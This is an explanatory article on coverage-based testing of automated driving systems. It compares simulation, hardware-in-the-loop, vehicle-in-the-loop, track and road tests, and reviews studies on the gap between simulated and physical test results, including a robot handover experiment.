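# Simulation and hardware test setups in coverage-based validation of self-driving vehicles

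## Coverage, test setups and the gap between simulation and reality

In coverage-based validation of self-driving vehicles, engineers define a set of situations, scenarios or requirements, test the vehicle against members of that set, and report the share tested, which is called the coverage. A test can run in software alone, on a physical vehicle, or on a mixture of the two, such as a physical car whose driving software receives pictures of a simulated street. Simulation is cheap and safe, so it can cover far more of the set than physical driving, and researchers rely on it heavily. Of the 26 coverage-based studies reviewed by Tahir and Alexander (2021) in *Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles*, 23 used only simulation. The value of a high coverage figure from simulation depends on whether a car that passes in simulation would also pass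 on a physical road.

### How an automated driving system works

The tests evaluate the automated driving system (ADS), the software and hardware that drive the vehicle. Most designs split the work into stages, which *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes as sensing, perception, planning and control.

When a pedestrian steps off a kerb, cameras record the scene, radar detects obstacles with radio waves, and lidar measures distances with laser light to produce a 3D point cloud. Perception software, usually built on neural networks, identifies the pedestrian in these data. It also works out where the car is (localization) by combining satellite positioning with motion sensors and by matching lidar points against a detailed map. A prediction step then estimates where the pedestrian will go. The planner chooses a response, such as slowing down,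 and turns it into a path and a speed. The control software converts these into steering and braking commands and sends them over the vehicle's internal network to the electronic control units that operate the hardware. Some newer systems replace most of this chain with one "end-to-end" neural network that maps sensor data directly to driving commands.

In either design, the stages form a loop. Braking changes the car's position, which changes what the cameras record next. A small error in one stage can therefore grow as it passes through the others, and testing the object detector alone would miss this.

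Developers build each ADS for an operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it should drive. A driverless taxi might have an ODD of city streets in one district, by day and night, without snow. The ODD limits what testers have to cover.

### Why road driving alone cannot validate it

The most obvious test, driving the car on public roads and counting crashes, takes a very long time to become informative because deaths are so rare per mile. Kalra and Paddock calculated how long in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report.

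Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile. If every mile carries the same independent risk, the chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − F)^n. Testers who want 95% confidence that the true rate lies below F need this chance to fall to 5%, so that a car as dangerous as F would get through the test only one time in twenty. Setting (1 − F)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F). For a very small F, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F, and the formula becomes:

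miles = −ln(0.05) / rate ≈ 3.0 / rate

Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, or 0.0000000109 per mile. Dividing 2.996 by that rate gives about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour covers 21.9 million miles a year, so it would need about 12.5 years to drive that distance.

That is the best case, and if one death occurs along the way, the same reasoning raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, rather than only showing that it is below a limit, requires about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many, which would take 400 years. Zhong, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation*,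 cite a figure of more than 11 billion miles for showing that an ADS is 20% safer than an average human driver.

More common events require far fewer test miles. Americans reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles, and at that rate the formula requires only about 4 million miles. A larger fleet would also shorten testing, since 3,000 cars at the same pace would cover 275 million miles in five months. But a fleet that large is already a deployed service, so the public would be exposed to the risk before the evidence was available. The formula also assumes a fixed failure rate, which a new software release or a new city can change. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) points out that software changes can require renewed evidence.

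Road driving is also a poor way to encounter rare events, because the tester can't control the traffic. A car may drive for months without a child running out from behind a bus at dusk. In scenario-based testing, engineers stage such events on a track or in a simulator. The United Nations' assessment method for automated driving combines the two approaches. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes the method as including virtual, proving-ground and public-road tests, an audit of the manufacturer, and monitoring of vehicles in service.

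### Three ways to count coverage

Engineers who choose their tests deliberately need a rule for judging whether they have chosen enough. Tahir and Alexander sorted these rules into three types, namely requirements coverage, scenario coverage and situation coverage. *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) still lists the same three.

Requirements coverage is the share of written requirements that the tests have checked. "The car shall stop for a pedestrian on a crossing" is one requirement, and a test of it needs a criterion for an acceptable stop.

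Scenario coverage is the share of scenarios on a list that have been tested. A scenario is a short account of how a traffic scene develops, such as a car cutting in from the left and then braking. Zhong and colleagues distinguish three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a description in words, a logical scenario gives ranges ("the car drives at 10 to 20 metres per second"), and a concrete scenario fixes every value ("15 metres per second"). Only concrete scenarios can run as tests, but their number is practically infinite, so testers normally count types of scenario instead.

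Situation coverage is the share of situations a vehicle might meet that have been tested. These situations include terrain, weather, other road users, internal faults such as a sticking wheel, and combinations of these. Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015) proposed the measure in *Situation coverage* because the other two lists can omit whatever the designers overlooked. Their example is a delivery robot that swerves off the road to avoid a pile-up, expecting grass, and slides on snow towards a group of children. If nobody wrote a requirement about snow, the robot can pass every requirement and still fail in this situation. Listing kinds of terrain and weather and combining them mechanically gives the tester another chance to notice the omission.

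A usable measure of coverage needs a finite list and a realistic prospect of reaching 100%, a condition that *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) adopts from Alexander's group. Miles driven and tests run are not coverage in this sense, because neither has an upper limit from which to calculate a percentage. The number of faults found also fails, because nobody knows the total. The paper's own measure pairs every scenario category with every tag, a label such as "actor at left". It counts the recorded scenarios for each pair, up to a required number n, then divides the sum of these counts by n times the number of pairs. Capping each count at n prevents a thousand examples of one common pair from making up for a missing pair.

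A test on drone recordings of German motorways used 10 categories and 18 tags, and reached 100% coverage even when it required ten examples of each pair. The tags described vehicle types, positions, relative speeds and manoeuvres. Coverage is measured only against what someone chose to list, and no tag described weather, so rain would not have changed the score.

### A worked example with 360 cells

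Suppose an ODD contains five road types (motorway, rural road, city street, junction, roundabout), four kinds of weather (dry, rain, fog, snow), three light levels (day, dusk, night) and six kinds of road user (car, lorry, bus, motorcyclist, cyclist, pedestrian). This gives 5 × 4 × 3 × 6 = 360 combinations. Each is a cell in a grid, such as "junction, rain, night, cyclist".

A simulator can run a test in every cell, which gives 100% coverage. A team with access to a track might manage twelve physical tests, each in a different cell, which would cover 12 of the 360 cells, or 3.3%.

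The coverage percentages depend on the rule for combining conditions. Alexander and colleagues mention a looser rule, under which testers need only cover every combination of a few elements at a time. If pairs are enough (such as "rain with night" or "rain with cyclist"), the grid contains 119 of them. Each test covers six pairs, so the same twelve track tests, if well chosen, can cover 72 pairs, or 61%.

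Counting a cell as covered after one test assumes that the ADS behaves the same way throughout the cell, or at least fails in the same way. Alexander and colleagues call this a uniformity hypothesis. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019), for example, builds its situation space from three distances, such as the smallest distance between the target and an obstacle, divides them into discrete steps, and treats any two runs in the same step as equivalent. For a cell labelled "rain", the assumption must hold for everything from drizzle to a cloudburst. A tester can require several runs per cell, but if the plan calls for three, one run in each of the 360 cells gives only 33% coverage.

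Simulation adds a second assumption, that the simulated condition contains whatever makes the physical one difficult. CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, has 14 weather settings in its source code, including precipitation, deposits of water on the ground, wetness, fog and wind, but none for spray, the water that wheels throw up behind a vehicle. Behind a lorry on a wet motorway, spray can hide the vehicle ahead from a camera and scatter the lidar's light. A tester who raises precipitation above its default of zero can still mark "rain" as covered in good faith. Rain accounts for 90 of the 360 cells, so a quarter of the coverage figure depends on that one model of rain. The team could add spray to the simulator themselves, but the coverage figure would not change, because the rain cells already count as covered.

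A cell can also be ticked too easily in another way.

Alexander and colleagues warn that a set of tests may cover every element on the list without challenging the vehicle, so they recommend situation coverage only alongside other criteria. A crude count marks "pedestrian" as covered if the simulated map contains one, even on a pavement that the car never approaches. A stricter count includes the pedestrian only if the car had to respond during the run.

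### Which parts are physical

"Simulated" and "physical" describe parts of a test, and one test can contain both. The 2026 survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues divides a test into six components:

- the scenario: the road and the environmental conditions;
- other road users and their behaviour;
- perception: the sensors and the observations they deliver to the ADS;
- localization: the estimate of the vehicle's own position and motion;
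- actuation: steering, braking, throttle and the way the vehicle moves in response;
- the control computer, together with the driving software on it.

In software-in-the-loop (SiL) testing, the ADS software drives a simulated vehicle in a simulated world. The software may be the same code that the car will use, but it runs on an ordinary computer, and none of the six components is physical.

Hardware-in-the-loop (HiL) testing connects physical equipment to a simulated world. The equipment is usually the car's control computer, which receives simulated sensor data and sends its commands back to the simulator. This can reveal timing problems, since a program that meets its deadlines on a workstation may miss them on the car's computer. Other HiL rigs instead attach a physical camera, radar or steering actuator, so readers can't tell from the term "HiL" alone which part is physical.

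In vehicle-in-the-loop (ViL) testing, a physical vehicle moves on a test bench or an empty site while a simulator supplies some or all of its sensor data. The AD-VILS platform combines a real car's actuators, localization system and control computer with simulated traffic and sensor data, so the car applies its real brakes for a simulated pedestrian.

Mixed reality (MR) inserts simulated objects into live data from the vehicle's own sensors. Sim-on-Wheels, for example, adds virtual road users to the sensor data of a physical car while the car drives.

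*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) describes ViL and MR setups built around one small robot car. In both, the simulator draws from the car's current position. In ViL it draws the whole scene, and the ADS receives only this artificial image. In MR it draws only the added objects, and the software lays them over the live camera image. For depth data, the software keeps whichever surface is closer at each pixel, so a virtual box hides the wall behind it. The ADS then sends its commands to the physical car, motion-capture cameras track the car's movement, and the simulator uses the new position to draw the next scene. The driving software ran on a workstation in every setup, which made the comparison fair but left the sixth component, an onboard control computer, untested.

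All six components are physical on both a track and a public road. On a track, people arrange the events and often use a dummy as the pedestrian, whereas nobody arranges the traffic on a public road. The table shows the usual pattern.

| Setup | Scenario | Other road users | Perception | Localization | Actuation | Control computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiL | simulated | simulated | simulated | simulated | simulated | simulated |
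| HiL (control computer attached) | simulated | simulated | simulated | simulated | simulated | physical |
| ViL (as in AD-VILS) | simulated | simulated | simulated | physical | physical | physical |
| MR | mostly physical | simulated or mixed | mixed | physical | physical | usually physical |
| Track test | physical | physical, staged | physical | physical | physical | physical |
| Road test | physical | physical | physical | physical | physical | physical |

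Recorded data do not fit neatly into this scheme. A video from a physical camera is a physical observation, but the footage does not change in response if the ADS brakes. Zhong and colleagues note that such replays quickly become unrealistic once the car leaves the recorded path.

### When the verdicts differ

The reality gap is the difference between a simulated observation or behaviour and its physical counterpart. In their 2025 experiment, Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish a perception gap, where simulated sensors deliver different data from physical ones, from an actuation gap, where the simulated vehicle moves differently from the physical one. Either can produce a behaviour gap, where the ADS drives differently in simulation than in reality. Fidelity is the accuracy with which a model reproduces chosen properties of the real thing. It can vary between properties, so a simulator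 may model tyres accurately but rain poorly.

A gap between simulation and reality matters to validation when it changes whether a test passes or fails. Suppose a car must stop at least 0.5 metres short of a pedestrian. It stops 1.5 metres short in simulation and 0.9 metres short on the track, so both tests pass despite the simulator's error of 0.6 metres. If the car had stopped 0.8 metres short in simulation, the same error would have put the physical car 0.2 metres from the pedestrian, and it would have failed the track test after passing the simulated one. Small errors are therefore most dangerous in tests that the car only just passes in simulation.

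Running the same test in both worlds has four possible outcomes:

| | Physical test passes | Physical test fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulated test passes** | agreement | false confidence |
| **Simulated test fails** | false alarm | agreement |

A false alarm wastes engineering time because the team looks for a fault that exists only in the simulator. False confidence can put a dangerous car on the road. An overall rate of agreement doesn't distinguish between these errors. For example, two simulators might each match the track results in 90% of tests, but one might produce only false alarms in the remaining tests and the other only false confidence.

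Filling in the table requires pairing simulated tests with physical ones, which are scarcer. In the 360-cell example, twelve track tests give twelve pairs and leave 348 simulated verdicts unchecked. If the team picks the twelve cells at random and all twelve pairs agree, the zero-failure reasoning from the mileage calculation applies, with cells in place of miles. At 95% confidence, the verdicts could still disagree in about 22% of the grid, or nearly 80 cells. If the team instead track-tests only simulated failures, to see whether they are genuine, every pair falls in the bottom row of the table. Those tests can reveal false alarms but not false confidence.

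## The 2020 review that counted test setups in coverage-based studies

Few of the researchers who measured coverage in the 2010s ran the physical tests needed to check a simulator's results. The evidence is a review of 26 studies that Tahir and Alexander presented at an IEEE conference on AI testing in April 2020. Their count of test setups is a useful record of how researchers worked at the time. But at least 11 of the 26 studies concerned something other than a road vehicle, and the count can't support Tahir and Alexander's further claim that hardware exposes many faults that simulation cannot.

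### How the authors chose the papers

Tahir and Alexander searched IEEE Xplore, the ACM Digital Library, SpringerLink, Scopus and Google Scholar. Their search strings paired testing terms, such as "verification" or "coverage", with terms for the system being tested, such as "self-driving car" or "autonomous system". They collected papers from each list of results until ten irrelevant titles came up in a row, which gave them 125 papers. The stopping point depends on the search engine's ranking and on which titles the researchers consider irrelevant, so another team might have stopped elsewhere.

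The reviewers included peer-reviewed papers, dissertations and technical reports written in English and dated from the decade up to August 2019. They left out driver-assistance systems that need constant human supervision. They excluded 36 papers based on their titles and abstracts, leaving 89. After reading those in full, they excluded another 63, mostly because the researchers had not used coverage-based testing, which left 26.

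Few papers dealt with coverage-based testing of self-driving cars, so the review also included papers on other autonomous systems, such as fleets of industrial robots. The reasoning was that the methods would carry over, which is plausible for ways of measuring coverage but less so for test setups, because a small indoor robot is far cheaper and safer to test physically than a car.

The review sorted the 26 papers in three ways:

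| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Test setup | simulation only 23, hardware only 1, both 2 |
| Coverage criterion | requirements 12, scenarios 8, situations 6 |
| Method of generating tests | pseudorandom 12, search-based 10, reinforcement learning 3, high-throughput testing 1 |

In pseudorandom generation, a program picks test conditions at random. A search-based program scores each test, for example by how close the vehicle came to a collision, and uses the scores to choose the next one. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to pick tests that earn a high reward. High-throughput testing looks for a small set of tests that still contains the required combinations, such as every pair of conditions. The two most common methods, which account for 22 of the papers, work best with many cheap runs, which is itself a strong reason to use a simulator.

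Twelve papers did not name a coverage criterion, so Tahir and Alexander inferred one. They had also planned to record other kinds of evidence, such as proofs on paper, but their three setup categories account for all 26 papers. These include Alexander's 2015 proposal of situation coverage and *An MBSE Approach for Development of Resilient Automated Automotive Systems* (2019), which its journal labels a concept paper. "Simulation only" may therefore include papers that mainly argue for a method.

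### What the 26 papers were about

The titles in the reference list give a rough breakdown by subject.

| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Cars or road traffic | 9 |
| Robots working with people | 3 |
| Other robots (cleaning, industrial, navigation, robot software) | 4 |
| Spacecraft | 2 |
| Aerial and ground robots working together | 1 |
| Software agents | 1 |
| Autonomous systems, robots or vehicles in general | 6 |

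Between 9 and 15 of the papers therefore concern road vehicles, depending on what the six general ones tested. Two of the nine definite ones are Parts I and II of one study on building libraries of test scenarios. Dejanira Araiza-Illan, a robotics researcher at the University of Bristol, co-wrote four of the papers on robots. Because of this overlap, the 26 papers reflect fewer than 26 independent decisions about how to test.

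One of the spacecraft entries also appears to have the wrong author. The list credits a paper on "autonomous space systems" to Gambi, who has another entry on self-driving cars, and places it in the proceedings of a road-transport conference. The subject fits a project at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory much better. That project, described in *A Formal Model for Assurance Case Development and Efficient Testing* (Smith, Feather and Huntsberger, 2019), combined structured safety arguments with high-throughput testing and tried the method on planning software for a small satellite. This possible error doesn't change the totals.

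### Which papers used hardware

Tahir and Alexander do not say which three papers involved hardware. One is easy to identify, and there are likely candidates for the other two.

Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) clearly used both setups in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*. They tested BERT 2, a robot that hands objects to people, in a simulator and then with volunteers in a laboratory.

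The other paper that used both is probably about spacecraft. James's 2016 MIT master's thesis, *Development of a verification and validation framework for autonomous soft-docking of spacecraft*, combined simulation with experiments aboard the International Space Station to check whether a spacecraft could keep control of its orientation after joining an object whose physical properties were poorly known.

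The hardware-only paper is most likely a 2017 conference paper by Shin and Woo on the "navigation coverage test" in IEC 62885-7, a standard for household cleaning robots. In the later edition of that standard, IEC/ASTM's *Surface cleaning appliances* (2020), testers put a robot on a physical test bed with furniture, door thresholds, curtains and a mirror. They calculate coverage from the cleaning head's passes over the floor, and a summary of the European edition, IEC/ASTM (2021), calls the result "area coverage". A robot vacuum that reaches 90% of the floor has 90% coverage in this sense, which is unrelated to the share of situations tested. The standard also does not address safety requirements. If Shin and Woo's paper is the hardware-only paper, it arguably did not belong in the review.

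These two identifications are uncertain. For example, *Testing of cooperative tasks for Unmanned Aerial and ground platforms* (Gaujens, Benini and colleagues, 2014) mostly describes simulation but mentions releasing code for "real targets". A reviewer might have counted it under hardware for that reason, though the machines would be drones and ground robots.

None of the papers that probably used hardware tested a car. If those identifications are right, all nine papers on road traffic relied on simulation alone, compared with 23 of the 26 papers overall.

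But researchers were also testing road vehicles with hardware at the time. The Tahir and Alexander list of 89 papers includes a 2018 vehicle-in-the-loop test environment, a 2018 mixed-reality testbed and a safety report from the robotaxi company Waymo. None of these reached the final 26. Most papers rejected at that stage didn't use coverage-based testing, so the people doing physical tests were probably not measuring coverage. The figure of 23 out of 26 applies only to researchers who did measure it, and is weak evidence about vehicle testing as a whole.

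### Whether hardware exposes faults that simulation cannot

Tahir and Alexander concluded from their count that researchers should use hardware more often, because "hardware can expose a lot of faults that a simulation cannot". Their reason was that the simulations in the papers they read were generally of low fidelity. But they reported no fidelity measurements for any simulator, and none of the six questions they used to score the papers' quality was about fidelity. They also did not compare the faults that researchers found in simulation with those found in hardware setups.

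The count of 23 doesn't show which setup finds more faults, because it would be the same whether or not those teams had found serious faults in simulation. Comparing the setups requires testing the same machine in both and recording the faults found in each. Among the 26 papers, the BERT 2 study did this in useful detail.

In that experiment the robot picked up an object, carried it to a person and held it out. It was supposed to let go once its sensors indicated that the person was looking at the object, had a hand in the right place and was pulling. The same control code ran in the simulator and on the physical robot. Webster and colleagues ran 100 simulated handovers, then 100 physical ones with ten volunteers. They then adjusted the simulator to match the physical results and ran it 500 more times.

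| Result | Simulation before tuning | Physical robot | Simulation after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful handovers | 80 of 100 | 88 of 100 | 439 of 500 |
| Robot dropped the object | 20 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 8 of 499 |
| Robot did not register the person's pull | none | 7 of 98 | 32 of 491 |
| Robot did not register the hand's position | none | 3 of 98 | 21 of 491 |
| Control software crashed | none | none | 1 of 500 |

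The first two success rates, 80% and 88%, are close enough that chance could explain the difference. In both setups, the robot failed the researchers' stricter requirement, a success rate of at least 95%, and met their more lenient one of at least 60%.

But the reasons for failure were almost entirely different. Every failure in the untuned simulator was a dropped object, whereas ten of the twelve physical failures came from sensors that did not register what the person was doing. Some volunteers pulled more gently than the simulated person ever did, and the motion-tracking system sometimes lost track of the object and reported the wrong position. An engineer with only the simulated results would have worked on the grip, which rarely failed in the physical tests, instead of the sensors.

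This supports the claim that hardware can expose faults that a simulation has missed, but not the stronger claim that simulation cannot expose them. Once the researchers knew about the sensor failures, they added them to the simulator by lowering the minimum pull from 5 newtons to 1 and making the simulated tracker misplace the object in 3.1% of readings. The tuned simulator then gave a success rate of 87.8%, against 88% for the physical robot. This match is limited evidence of the simulator's accuracy, because the researchers had tuned it to those same 100 physical trials and did not test it against new ones. Webster and colleagues also caution that the overall figure overstates the simulator's accuracy, since the rates of individual failures match less well.

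The simulator also exposed a fault that had not appeared on the physical robot. In one of the 500 simulated runs, the control software crashed after it failed to connect to the motion planner in time. If the physical robot crashed at the same rate of 0.2%, there would be about an 82% chance of seeing no crash in 100 physical trials (0.998^100 ≈ 0.82). However, the researchers note that the computing load of the simulation could have caused the delay, in which case the crash might never happen on the physical robot.

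Some disagreements between the two setups came from how the researchers had written a pass criterion, so a more realistic simulator would not have fixed them. One requirement was that the robot should hand over the object if the person is ready. In the laboratory, the researchers judged readiness by watching the person, so each of the ten sensor errors counted as a failure. In the simulator, an automatic checker treated the person as ready only if the robot's sensors registered them as ready. When a sensor missed a person who was ready, the checker recorded a pass because the robot had kept hold of the object. This happened 53 times, which equals the number of sensor errors in the tuned simulation (32 + 21).

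The physical trials also revealed a gap in the coverage of the simulated tests. Another requirement limited the speed of the robot's hand when it was within 10 centimetres of a person. The simulated robot and person never came that close, so none of the 500 runs tested this requirement. The physical trials tested it 90 times, and the robot passed each time.

These percentages don't apply to cars, which have different sensors and move much faster. But the study shows why fault counts alone are a poor way to choose between setups. A hundred physical trials revealed the common sensor problems, which nobody had thought to simulate, while a rare software crash appeared only after hundreds of simulated runs.

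### Situation coverage since the review

The review includes papers only up to August 2019, so its count is out of date. The 2026 survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues, which covers 235 studies, is a better guide to current practice. Alexander and others have continued to work on situation coverage, the least used of the three criteria in the review, mostly to establish whether it helps testers find faults.

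Hawkins and Alexander ran the first of these experiments in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, published in November 2019, just after the review's cutoff. They programmed a simple simulated car and inserted known faults to see whether the tests would reveal them. Their three distance measures, with six levels each, gave a grid of 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 cells. One test generator drew road maps at random but ran a map only if it fell into an empty cell. A second generator ran every map it drew, for the same computing time.

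The coverage-guided generator filled about 170 cells, or 80% of the grid. The random generator ran 218 maps but filled only about 78 cells, or 36%. In this experiment, the two found faults about equally well, with a very slight advantage for the guided generator, even though it covered about twice as much of the grid.

The experiment was not a demanding test of situation coverage. Hawkins and Alexander chose their three measures because they were easy to implement, and very different maps could fall into the same cell. The simulated car also had so many unplanned faults that they used only 7 of their 20 seeded faults, picking ones that were relatively easy to trigger. A better test generator has little advantage in finding such faults. They concluded that situation coverage probably has no significant benefit for simple research software, but expected it to be valuable for more complex and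 mature systems.

Tahir and Alexander moved to a more realistic simulator, CARLA, in *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021). They built a test generator for road intersections that counts how often it has produced each situation. It uses these counts to choose the next batch, first covering situations it has not yet produced and then evening out the repetitions. They again set out to compare the method with random generation on seeded faults, and also asked whether it gives testers more confidence in the safety measurements.

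Seeded faults are a reasonable way to compare two test generators inside one simulator, but they can't reveal what the simulator lacks, because researchers can only insert defects they have already thought of. Several of the 2019 faults imitated defective sensors, for example by halving the distance at which the car could detect road markings. In the BERT 2 study, researchers made the simulated tracker lose the object only after they had watched the physical one do it.

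Later work has also kept to simulation. *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (December 2025) defines a situation partly as the arrangement of the space before a simulation begins, and uses situation coverage to track which arrangements have occurred and how often.

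## The 2026 survey of 235 studies on how simulation differs from reality

Tahir and Alexander recorded whether each study used simulation, hardware or both, but not whether the two gave the same results. The October 2026 survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues comes closer to answering that question. It covers 235 studies that measured the reality gap or tried to narrow it, and records what supplied each part of the test and what the researchers checked their results against. Most of the studies compare simulation with reality in some way, but the reviewers did not collect the information needed to count how many showed that a difference turned a pass into a fail.

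### How the reviewers found the studies

On 4 May 2026 the reviewers searched Scopus, a database of peer-reviewed research, for papers whose title, abstract or keywords contained a term from each of three groups. The first group concerned testing ("test", "quality", "validation"), and the second named the system ("self-driving", "autonomous vehicle", "automated driving"). The third linked simulation with reality, and a paper could match it by mentioning simulation together with the word "real", a phrase such as "reality gap", or in-the-loop testing.

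The search returned 4,195 papers in English from 2018 onwards. The reviewers dropped 1,009 because they could not verify that the publisher or conference used peer review. They rejected another 2,899 as irrelevant and 52 because they were themselves surveys, which left 235. To be relevant, a paper had to measure or reduce a difference between simulation and reality that matters for testing an ADS. The reviewers excluded papers that only used a simulator or only trained a driving system in one.

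Of the 235 studies, 56 only measured the gap between simulation and reality, 103 only tried to narrow it, and 76 did both. The most common way to narrow it, used in 56 studies, was to connect physical equipment to a simulation. Another 41 used generative models, for example to make simulated camera images look more like photographs. Others modelled the physics of sensors, made simulated traffic behave more like human drivers, or rebuilt scenes from recordings and crash reports.

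### What the survey means by "simulated" and "real"

For each study, the reviewers coded the six components of a test, from the scenario to the control computer, once for the proposed method and once for the reference, meaning whatever the researchers compared the method with. Suppose a team adds rain to a simulator's lidar and compares the output with lidar recordings from a wet road. Perception is then simulated in the method and real in the reference. Neither side includes steering or braking, so actuation is "not modelled" in both.

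With 235 studies and six components, this gives 1,410 codes for the methods and as many for the references.

| Code | What supplies the component | Methods | References |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | a general-purpose simulator or physics model | 580 | 131 |
| Pseudo-sim | a separate model not built from real measurements | 7 | 1 |
| Pseudo-real | a separate model or reconstruction built from real measurements | 89 | 5 |
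| Mixed | real and simulated elements in the same run | 88 | 13 |
| Both | separate real and simulated runs | 72 | 39 |
| Real | entirely real-world content | 176 | 550 |
| Not modelled | nothing, because the component is absent | 398 | 671 |

To summarize each study, the reviewers grouped its components into the scene, the sensing and the control of the vehicle. All three groups were simulated in 48 of the 235 methods (20%) and real in 3. The other 184 methods mixed different kinds of content or left something out. Among the references, 55 had real content in all three groups and 14 were fully simulated. Another 40 had no content in any group, sometimes because the researchers made no comparison.

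A reference counts as "real" if its content came from the real world, even as a recording. Eighteen studies used KITTI, a public collection of data recorded from a car. A team that compares simulated images with KITTI images has a real reference for perception, even if it did not record any driving data itself. Of the 55 references with real content throughout, 50 included experiments with a physical vehicle or other hardware, and 5 relied on recordings alone.

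A recording is a sensible reference for claims about sensor data but not for claims about driving, because it doesn't respond to what the ADS does. The studies' choice of references partly follows this division. Existing recordings were the most common source for the reference among studies whose method included perception (73 of 184), while a physical vehicle was the most common among those whose method included actuation (58 of 136).

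The code "simulated" can also be misleading, because it includes simulators that engineers have tuned with measurements from real roads. The figure of 48 describes only the proposed methods, so a study can be among the 48 even if its authors checked the method against a physical car.

### Which parts of the gap researchers studied

Of the 235 studies, 84 focused mainly on perception, 51 on the scenario, 22 on the gap as a whole, 21 on actuation and 15 on the behaviour of other road users. The remaining 42 gave equal weight to several aspects. No study had localization as a main aspect, alone or in combination, but it appears seven times in the reviewers' broader list of everything each study investigated.

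Localization was missing from 144 of the 235 references, actuation from 147 and the control computer from 152. Omitting localization matters because a simulator has the car's exact position. If testers pass that position straight to the planner, they won't discover that the physical car leaves its lane when tall buildings disturb its satellite positioning. A study can reasonably leave out some components, since a team checking a rain model doesn't need to include the brakes, but each omission limits what the comparison can show about driving.

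Of the 235 studies, 91 reported no hardware, 76 used full-size vehicles, and 9 used small ones. Full-size vehicles were most common in research on how the car moves, while studies that reported no hardware most often concerned cameras or traffic. Only three studies used a chamber that produces artificial rain, fog or spray. CARLA was the most common simulator, used in 45 studies, but its weather settings don't include spray.

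Of the 235 studies, 89 tested no driving function. They examined a simulator, a traffic model or a test rig, so they gave no pass or fail result for an ADS. Only 37 studies tested a complete ADS, from sensing to actuation. Most of the rest tested one part, such as an object detector or cruise control.

### From a discrepancy to a changed verdict

Lambertenghi and colleagues describe a causal chain from a discrepancy between simulation and reality to a test's pass or fail verdict. The discrepancy has to change how the ADS behaves, and the changed behaviour has to change the verdict. Making simulated images more realistic may have no effect on the driving, while a small timing error can change the verdict if the car only just stops in time.

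At 50 km/h, for instance, a control computer that starts braking 50 milliseconds later than the simulated one adds about 0.7 metres to the stopping distance. A car that passed in simulation with half a metre to spare would then fail.

There is some evidence on how discrepancies between simulation and reality affect a driving system's behaviour. For cameras, *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation in Autonomous Driving* (2024) found that image-quality scores do not consistently track this behaviour, possibly because they include differences that the system ignores. *Quantifying Fidelity* (2025) therefore proposes comparing the features that determine the system's output. It uses explanation methods to locate these features separately in real and synthetic images, measures how well they match, and adjusts the image generator accordingly. On images not used for the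 adjustment, the match improved and the system's task performance stayed within a preset tolerance.

Sagmeister, Kounatidis and colleagues (2026) studied vehicle motion in *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving*. They derived simpler models from a detailed vehicle model, ran path-following controllers with these models more than 550 times, and compared the results with data from a driverless race car that reached 267 km/h at Monza. The results show how simplifying the model changes the driving, though a simpler model may be enough for a city taxi, which puts much less strain on its tyres. Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that such work doesn't establish that a more detailed model always makes test conclusions more reliable.

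Across the survey, 132 studies made a direct or matched comparison between simulation and reality. That sounds like strong evidence, but the comparison might concern pixels, detected objects, speeds or crashes. The reviewers sorted the measurements that bear on the chain into four families:

| What the researchers measured | Studies |
|---|---|
| Sensor data or perception | 107 |
| How the ADS drove | 96 |
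| Vehicle dynamics, such as acceleration | 37 |
| Safety outcomes, such as collisions | 34 |

Only 61 studies used two or more of these families, nine used at least three, and three used all four. The totals imply that 140 studies used just one family and 34 used none. In the safety outcomes family, which is the closest to a verdict, 26 studies reported collision rates and only eight reported a pass/fail or disengagement rate (a disengagement is a handover from the ADS to a human driver).

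Even the 61 studies may not connect their measurements. A team could show that its simulated images resemble real ones and report how often the car crashed, without finding out whether the images affected the crashes. The survey's figures therefore can't show that a discrepancy changed a verdict in any of these studies, although some may contain that evidence.

Other researchers could look for it if they had the original data, but 188 of the 235 studies (80%) reported no public code, data or other material. Only seven released a dataset, and two of those also released code.

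To establish the whole chain, researchers would need to run the same ADS through matching simulated and physical scenarios while varying one discrepancy at a time. They would have to repeat runs, because the same test can produce different results, and use the same pass criterion in simulation and in the physical tests. Applying a criterion automatically can go wrong, as in the BERT 2 handover study, where the automatic checker accepted runs that a person watching the robot would have failed. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for shared collections of paired tests that report false confidence and false alarms separately, and that distinguish routine scenarios from those near the pass limit.

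### Studies the reviewers may have missed

The survey leaves out industrial reports, papers not in English and anything published before 2018. The search terms may also have missed some research. The reviewers adjusted their query until it found ten studies they already knew, so those ten are a poor basis for estimating how many others it missed.

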